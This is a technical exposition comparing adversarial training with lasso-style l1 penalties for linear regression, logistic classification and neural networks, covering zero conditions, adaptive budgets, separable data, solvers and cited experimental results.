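If two features are identical, predictions depend only on the sum of their coefficients. With a total weight of 2, the coefficient pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) give the same predictions and the same l1 norm. All three therefore have the same objective value under the lasso, and likewise under l-infinity adversarial training, so the result depends on the solver. With an l2 budget, the even split would have the lowest adversarial loss.

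This indifference can be a drawback when the duplicates are repeated measurements of the same quantity. Averaging the readings of two sensors reduces independent random errors, but it doesn't protect against an adversary who can shift both readings by δ in the same direction.

The choice of units can also decide which feature keeps a nonzero coefficient. If one duplicate is recorded in centimeters and the other in millimeters, the millimeter version gets all the weight because its coefficient can be a tenth as large for the same effect. In the four-point example, adversarial training with δ = 0.2 drops the second feature. If that feature is multiplied by 10, the solution keeps it, with a coefficient equivalent to 0.45 in the original units, because the adversary can then change the feature by only 2% of its size instead of 20%.

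Rescaling a feature can change whether the irrepresentable condition holds. Dividing x₃ by 2 in Zhao and Yu's example reduces the total from 4/3 to 2/3, and selection becomes consistent. The usual remedy is to rescale all features to the same spread, which also makes each feature's budget proportional to its original spread. This suits selection better than robustness if the real measurement errors are not proportional to those spreads.

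### Adaptive adversarial training

Xie and Huo propose a two-step method that gives each feature its own budget. The analyst first fits ordinary least squares to get coefficients β̂ⱼ, then runs adversarial training with a radius of δ/|β̂ⱼ| for feature j. The worst-case loss on an example becomes

(|r| + δΣ|βⱼ|/|β̂ⱼ|)²

The adversary gets a larger budget for features with smaller least-squares coefficients, so it can remove those features easily, while features with large coefficients shrink less.

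The four-point example has least-squares coefficients of 3 and 0.5. At δ = 0.12, the two radii are 0.04 and 0.24, and the solution is about (2.92, 0). Ordinary adversarial training reduces the first coefficient to 2.5 before it sets the second to zero.

The method adapts Zou's adaptive lasso, which divides each coefficient's penalty by a power of the size of an initial estimate. The goal is to identify which coefficients are truly nonzero and estimate them as accurately as if that set had been known in advance.

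Adaptive adversarial training sets the right coefficients to zero in large samples if 1/2 < γ < 1. For a true feature, β̂ⱼ converges to a nonzero value, so the feature's radius shrinks faster than 1/√n and causes no bias in the limit. For a null feature, β̂ⱼ is about the size of 1/√n, so the radius is much larger than 1/√n and the coefficient becomes exactly zero with probability tending to 1. Xie and Huo prove this without assuming the irrepresentable condition or K = 0. With ten independent Gaussian features, three of them relevant, the total variance of the coefficients falls from ten units to three.

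They tested the method on the ten-feature design described above. The table gives the distance ‖β̂ − β\*‖₂ between the fitted and true coefficients, with η = 1.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, γ = 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.460 | 0.242 |
| Adversarial, γ = 1/2 | 0.241 | 0.161 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Adversarial, γ = 1 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
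| Adaptive, γ = 2/3 | 0.161 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.025 |

The adaptive method has about half the error of ordinary adversarial training at γ = 1/2 when n = 1,000. Its advantage over γ = 1, which is almost the same as least squares here, is small and appears only in the larger samples. The experiment used the first n examples of one simulated dataset, with no reported repetitions. The errors are also hard to reconcile with the stated noise variance of 0.01, at which least squares should have an error of about 0.01 when n = 1,000, a third of the value reported for γ = 1. The results are therefore better evidence of the general pattern than of the exact size of the improvement.

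In a logistic regression simulation with two relevant features out of ten, the adaptive method's error at n = 10,000 was 0.014, compared with 0.032 for γ = 1/2. On California house prices, its squared prediction error with 1,500 training examples was 0.321, compared with 0.341 for γ = 1/2 and 0.323 for γ = 1. But with 100 examples, its error was 0.638, compared with 0.355 for γ = 1/2, presumably because the initial estimates were poor. The housing data can't be used to test whether the method sets the right coefficients to zero, because nobody knows which of the true coefficients are zero.

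With adaptive budgets, a feature's units no longer matter, because changing them changes its budget in the same proportion. But δ now has the units of the output. In the Gaussian design, the method drops a null feature when Z² is at most about 0.80nδ/σ, so the right δ depends on the noise level, as the right penalty does for the lasso. The initial least-squares fit also requires more examples than features, and near-duplicate features make its weights unreliable.

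### Adding an l1 penalty to adversarial training

Xing, Song and Cheng use an adversary with an l2 budget for robustness and add a separate l1 penalty, λ‖β‖₁, to the adversarial loss for sparsity.

Xing, Song and Cheng keep the radius fixed as the data grow, so their target is the most robust coefficient vector, not the true one. If the true coefficients are sparse and the relevant features are uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones, the most robust coefficients are also guaranteed to be sparse. For uncorrelated Gaussian features with equal variance, the paper proves that the penalized estimator converges to the most robust coefficients even when features far outnumber examples. The penalty λ has to be at least proportional to √(s·log p / n), where s is the number of nonzero coefficients in the target. Since this minimum goes to zero as n grows, the penalty helps to find the target without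 changing it.

The l1 term from a fixed l-infinity budget does change the coefficients that training converges to. Suppose the true coefficients in the ten-feature design are again 1, 0.8, −0.4 and seven zeros, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.5. With unlimited data, the first three estimates converge to about 0.41, 0.21 and 0. Adversarial training correctly drops the seven null features, but it also drops the third feature, which does affect the output, because using it would increase the expected error under attack.

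An analyst can combine an l-infinity budget with a lasso penalty, choosing δ to match the expected attacks and λ to filter out noise. In the Gaussian design with a small radius, the threshold for dropping a null feature is then about

0.80·√n·δ + √n·λ/(2σ)

standard errors. With 100 examples and an expected attack radius of 0.02, the adversary contributes only 0.16 standard errors, so the lasso penalty has to do most of the selection. Choosing that penalty again requires knowledge of the noise.

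Xing, Song and Cheng also tried both combinations on a neural network trained to classify small photographs. With an l-infinity budget, adding the l1 penalty raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8% on clean images and from 50.3% to 54.3% under attack. With an l2 budget, it raised accuracy from 84.3% to 86.6% on clean images and from 61.8% to 63.1% under attack. So the penalty was not redundant even under an l-infinity budget. In a network, however, the penalty applies to the weights, whereas the adversary's effect depends on the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. In a linear model the weights and slopes are the same numbers, so the two l1 terms overlap much more.

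## Classification: the l1 term sits inside the loss

In classification, a model can classify an example correctly by a large margin, and an attack on that example then hardly raises the loss. With the squared loss used in regression, even a perfectly fitted example has a worst-case loss of δ²‖β‖₁². Because of this difference, adversarial training is less closely related to the lasso in classification than in regression, and on some datasets the classification training problem has no solution.

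### The logistic objective

Each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. A linear classifier predicts the sign of β·xᵢ, so the margin mᵢ = yᵢ(β·xᵢ) is positive when the prediction is correct. Logistic regression minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)), which falls as the margins grow.

As in regression, an l-infinity adversary can shift β·xᵢ by up to δ‖β‖₁ in either direction. Here it always lowers the margin, so adversarial training solves

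minimize over β: (1/n)·Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(β·xᵢ) + δ‖β‖₁))

The lasso's counterpart for classification is l1-penalized logistic regression, which adds the norm outside the loss:

minimize over β: (1/n)·Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(β·xᵢ))) + λ‖β‖₁

Suppose δ‖β‖₁ = 1. The attack raises the loss by about 1 on an example with a margin of −5, by 0.62 at a margin of 0, and by only 0.01 at a margin of 5. The penalty λ‖β‖₁ does not depend on the margin.

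### When a coefficient is zero

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label after the attack:

pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ − δ‖β‖₁))

This is also the slope of the loss, so lowering the attacked margin by a tiny amount raises the loss by pᵢ times that amount. Raising βⱼ from zero to a tiny positive ε changes the margin of example i by εyᵢxᵢⱼ and lets the adversary lower it by a further δε, so the objective changes by about

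(ε/n)·(δΣpᵢ − Σpᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ)

As with the squared loss, allowing for both signs of βⱼ gives the zero condition:

|Σpᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ δΣpᵢ

For l1-penalized logistic regression, the condition is |Σqᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ nλ, where qᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(mᵢ)) is the error probability without an attack.

The adversary pulls a nonzero coefficient toward zero with strength δ times the average of the pᵢ, so its pull shrinks as the examples become confidently correct, while the lasso's stays at λ. The benefit of using a feature also scales with the pᵢ and shrinks at the same rate. A feature therefore enters the model only if the average of yᵢxᵢⱼ, weighted by the pᵢ, exceeds δ in absolute value. Growing confidence does not by itself let weak features in, although it does let the nonzero coefficients keep growing.

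At β = 0, every pᵢ is 1/2, so the zero model is optimal when

δ ≥ maxⱼ |(1/n)·Σyᵢxᵢⱼ|

If the two classes are the same size, this average is half the difference between the feature's means in the two classes. At that radius, the adversary can make the two means equal.

With the exponential loss, exp(−mᵢ), the l1 term does separate. The attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, exp(δ‖β‖₁), so the logarithm of the objective is

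log((1/n)·Σexp(−mᵢ)) + δ‖β‖₁

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove that if the radius is large enough for adversarial training with the exponential loss to have a solution, that solution also minimizes the mean exponential loss plus an ordinary norm penalty. Comparing slopes gives a matching λ equal to δ times the mean exponential loss at the solution, so λ again depends on the data. The logistic loss can't be separated exactly into a loss and a penalty in this way, because the attack does not multiply all the error probabilities by the same factor. With δ‖β‖₁ = 1, error probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.73 and 0.13, so their ratio falls from 10 to about 6.

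### The comparison with weight decay in 2014

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the logistic objective and compared it with l1 weight decay, the neural-network term for an l1 penalty. (Their printed formula also multiplies the norm by the label, so the attack would lower the loss on examples labeled −1, when it should raise the loss for both labels.) They noted that the adversarial penalty can disappear once the model is confident, whereas weight decay persists, but that this is not guaranteed and that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits.

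The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. An ordinary logistic regression confused 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time, but 99% of the time when an adversary could change every pixel by 0.25. Adversarial training with δ = 0.25 also worked well for maxout networks, a type of neural network. An l1 penalty on the first layer, however, was too strong even at 0.0025, and the network's error on its training data stayed above 5%. Smaller penalties allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

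Fading explains only part of this hundredfold gap. In a linear model, the adversary's pull is δ times the mean error probability under attack. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained networks still misclassified 17.9% of attacked images, with an average confidence of 81.4%, so its mean error probability was at least about 0.15. This reduces the pull from 0.25 to about 0.04. They also trained on an even mix of clean and attacked images, which halves the pull to about 0.02, still well above 0.0025. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the structure of the network. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that weight decay overestimates the damage an adversary can do, because it treats the scores for different classes as if each could be attacked separately, when a single perturbation usually can't damage them all. They expected hidden layers to make this overestimate worse.

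*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) went back to logistic regression on 3s and 7s, where strong penalties caused no such failure. With a coefficient of 3.25 in that paper's scaling, test error stayed at about 4%. Under a fast gradient sign attack, error was 43% with l1 weight decay and 64% with l2. It makes sense that l1 did better, since this is an l-infinity attack.

### Which features shrink

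The central theorem of *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes how training changes the weights of single-layer models. Each feature is shifted so that its mean is aⱼ in the positive class and −aⱼ in the negative class, so the size of aⱼ measures how strongly the feature is associated with the label. Stochastic gradient descent then draws a random example, attacks it, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

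Take a feature that is independent of the others within each class, and suppose its coefficient is positive. With a step size of 1, the expected change in the coefficient is at most

p̄·(aⱼ − δ)

where p̄ is the mean error probability under attack. If the feature's strength is below the radius, its coefficient shrinks on average, and it shrinks faster the further below it is. The bound is an inequality because examples on which the feature agrees strongly with the label have larger margins, and so count for less. The theorem also covers groups of features and other convex losses, such as the hinge loss.

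The bound becomes exact as the coefficient approaches zero, so with unlimited data the zero condition for such a feature is |aⱼ| ≤ δ, whatever the other features do. For the l1 penalty, the condition is |aⱼ|·q̄ ≤ λ, where q̄ is the mean error probability without an attack, so it depends on the other features. Adversarial training drops a feature of strength |aⱼ| = 0.1 at δ = 0.1. The l1 penalty drops it at λ = 0.05 when the model predicts at chance (q̄ = 0.5), but at λ = 0.01 when other features have reduced q̄ to 0.1.

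Chalasani and colleagues also compared the two methods using logistic regression on real data. They used the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for sparser explanations, to measure how far each prediction depended on only a few features. The table shows changes relative to a model with neither an adversary nor a penalty.

| Dataset | Method | Rise in Gini index | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
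| Mushroom | Adversarial, δ = 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% |
| Mushroom | l1 penalty, λ = 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | Adversarial, δ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% |
| Spambase | l1 penalty, λ = 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.1% |

At these settings, the methods give similar results on Mushroom. On Spambase, adversarial training gives slightly sparser explanations and loses slightly more accuracy. The Gini index measures concentration, not how many coefficients are exactly zero.

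### Data that remain separable under attack

Suppose some coefficients classify every training example correctly even under attack, so that yᵢ(β·xᵢ) > δ‖β‖₁ for every i. Doubling the coefficients doubles every attacked margin and reduces the loss. The loss approaches zero as the coefficients grow but never reaches it, so no finite coefficients are optimal. This happens whenever δ is below

γ = max over ‖β‖₁ = 1 of minᵢ yᵢ(β·xᵢ)

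When the attack radius is above γ, any nonzero coefficients misclassify at least one attacked example. Scaling up the coefficients without limit then makes the loss grow without limit, so a finite solution exists. L1-penalized logistic regression has a finite solution for every positive λ, because the penalty keeps growing after the loss has flattened out.

This matters most when features outnumber examples, since a linear model can then usually separate any labels. In regression, this situation leads to the minimum-l1-norm interpolator at small radii, but in classification the objective does not determine the coefficients. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of β, which depends on the optimizer.

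Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry and colleagues had shown that, on clean separable data, its direction tends to the one with the largest l2 margin, meaning the unit-length β whose smallest margin is largest. Li and colleagues proved that under an l-infinity attack with δ < γ, it instead tends to the direction that solves

maximize over ‖β‖₂ = 1: minᵢ yᵢ(β·xᵢ) − δ‖β‖₁

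The l1 norm comes from the adversary and the l2 norm from gradient descent. If the adversary has an l2 budget instead, the attack subtracts the same δ from the margins of every unit-length β, so gradient descent converges to the same direction as in clean training, but faster.

For l-infinity attacks, the proof by Li and colleagues required step sizes that are exponentially small in the square root of the number of features, far smaller than anyone uses. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) extends the result to any constant step size. It also shows that the distance between the direction after t steps and its limit is at most proportional to ln ln t / ln t, and that this rate can't be improved in general. The ratio falls extremely slowly, from about 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion.

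The limiting direction obeys a soft-thresholding rule. An equivalent problem is to find the β with the smallest l2 norm for which every attacked margin is at least 1. Its optimality conditions give

βⱼ proportional to sign(vⱼ)·max(|vⱼ| − δ, 0)

where vⱼ is a weighted average of yᵢxᵢⱼ over the examples with the smallest attacked margin. A feature drops out of the limiting direction only if |vⱼ| ≤ δ. For a single example, vⱼ is just yxⱼ, so if every feature value is larger than δ in absolute value, the direction has no zeros at all.

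### A two-point example

Feng and Paudice illustrate the limit with two examples, both labeled +1, and no constant term:

- Example 1 has features (1/2, 1/4).
- Example 2 has features (1/2, 1/2).

In clean training, example 1 has the smaller margin whenever the second coefficient is positive, so the best direction points along example 1, about (0.89, 0.45).

With δ = 1/4 and positive coefficients, the attacked margins are

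- Example 1: β₁/2 + β₂/4 − (β₁ + β₂)/4 = β₁/4
- Example 2: β₁/2 + β₂/2 − (β₁ + β₂)/4 = (β₁ + β₂)/4

The smaller margin no longer depends on the second coefficient. Making that coefficient nonzero only uses up part of the unit length, so the best direction is (1, 0).

At smaller radii, the second coefficient does not vanish. Soft-thresholding example 1 gives a direction proportional to (1/2 − δ, 1/4 − δ):

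| δ | Limiting direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 0.1 | (0.94, 0.35) |
| 0.2 | (0.99, 0.16) |
| 0.25 up to 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| Above 0.5 | None, because all coefficients are zero |

On the same data, l1-penalized logistic regression sets the second coefficient to zero for every positive λ, whereas adversarial training with a tiny radius keeps it nonzero. Increasing β₁ lowers the logistic loss at rate (q₁ + q₂)/4, and increasing β₂ lowers it at rate q₁/8 + q₂/4. When the first rate equals λ, the second is below λ, so increasing β₂ from zero would increase the penalty more than it reduces the loss.

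At δ = 1/4, too, the second coefficient is zero only in the limiting direction. Feng and Paudice show that the first coefficient grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so the second grows without bound, but ever more slowly than the first. With a step size of 1, the second is still about a fifth of the first after a million steps.

An optimizer that changes only the coefficient with the steepest slope at each step would give a different answer. On these two examples that coefficient is always the first, so the direction is exactly (1, 0) even without an adversary.

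### A solver that reaches exact zeros

Plain gradient steps rarely leave a coefficient at exactly zero, even when the optimum is finite. Away from zero, the adversary's pull on a coefficient does not weaken as the coefficient gets smaller. If each step moves a useless coefficient by 0.05 toward zero, then a coefficient of 0.02 jumps to −0.03, then back to 0.02, and so on. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but slow the rest of the training. If a coefficient lands on zero, the usual convention sets the adversary's pull to zero there, so the next step generally moves the coefficient away.

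Feng and Paudice prove that these oscillations can delay convergence. Their example has one feature of size 2 and many features smaller than δ. The coefficients of the small features keep jumping across zero, so the loss rises infinitely often. For any number of steps T above 64/δ, they construct such a dataset on which the loss after T steps is above a fixed level, whatever the constant step size. The construction needs 16T⁴ small features, or about 286 million for 65 steps, and the level is low, at most about 0.005 for δ = 1. On any fixed dataset that remains separable under attack, the loss still falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

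*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* avoids the kink by introducing an extra variable t in place of the l1 norm. Apart from a rescaling of t that speeds up convergence, the problem becomes

minimize over β and t: (1/n)·Σ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ + δt)) subject to t ≥ ‖β‖₁

A larger t increases the loss, so t equals ‖β‖₁ at the solution and the problem is the same as before. But the objective is now smooth, and the kink appears only in the constraint.

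The solver uses projected gradient descent. Each iteration takes a gradient step in β and t. If the result violates the constraint, the solver moves to the nearest point that satisfies it, usually by soft-thresholding every coefficient by some τ and raising t by the same amount. The value of τ is the one that makes the new t equal the l1 norm of the new β.

For example, suppose a gradient step ends at coefficients (3, 0.4) and t = 2. The l1 norm is 3.4, which exceeds t. With τ = 0.5, the coefficients become (2.5, 0) and t becomes 2.5. The second coefficient is now exactly zero, whereas the reweighted ridge regressions used for the squared loss produce coefficients that only approach zero.

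Finding τ takes little more than sorting the coefficients. The smooth objective also allows faster convergence. To make the guaranteed error 100 times smaller, plain subgradient descent needs 10,000 times as many steps, projected gradient descent needs 100 times as many, and projected gradient descent with momentum needs 10 times as many. The paper recommends the momentum version for most problems and a stochastic method called SAGA when there are many training examples.

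On the two-point data at δ = 1/4, this solver (without the rescaling) keeps the second coefficient at exactly zero from the first step, whereas gradient descent on the same objective makes it grow without limit. The first coefficient grows without limit under both methods because no finite solution exists.

### Neural networks

Chalasani and colleagues found a much larger difference between adversarial training and an l1 penalty for image classifiers than for logistic regression. On three image datasets, adversarial training raised the Gini index by 0.06 to 0.08, while an l1 penalty on the weights raised it by 0.004 to 0.022. Accuracy fell by 0.4% to 4.7%, and neither method had consistently smaller losses.

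*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* offers an explanation for two-layer networks. The paper lets the number of examples and neurons grow while the radius and the weight decay shrink to zero at the same rate. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, training then selects one that minimizes the average l1 norm of the input gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs) plus α times a measure of the network's complexity. The input gradient of a linear model is its coefficient vector w, so the penalty becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. The theorem requires weight decay and covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses. In experiments on larger image networks, stronger l-infinity attacks during training led to sparser gradients, while l2 attacks and weight decay did not.
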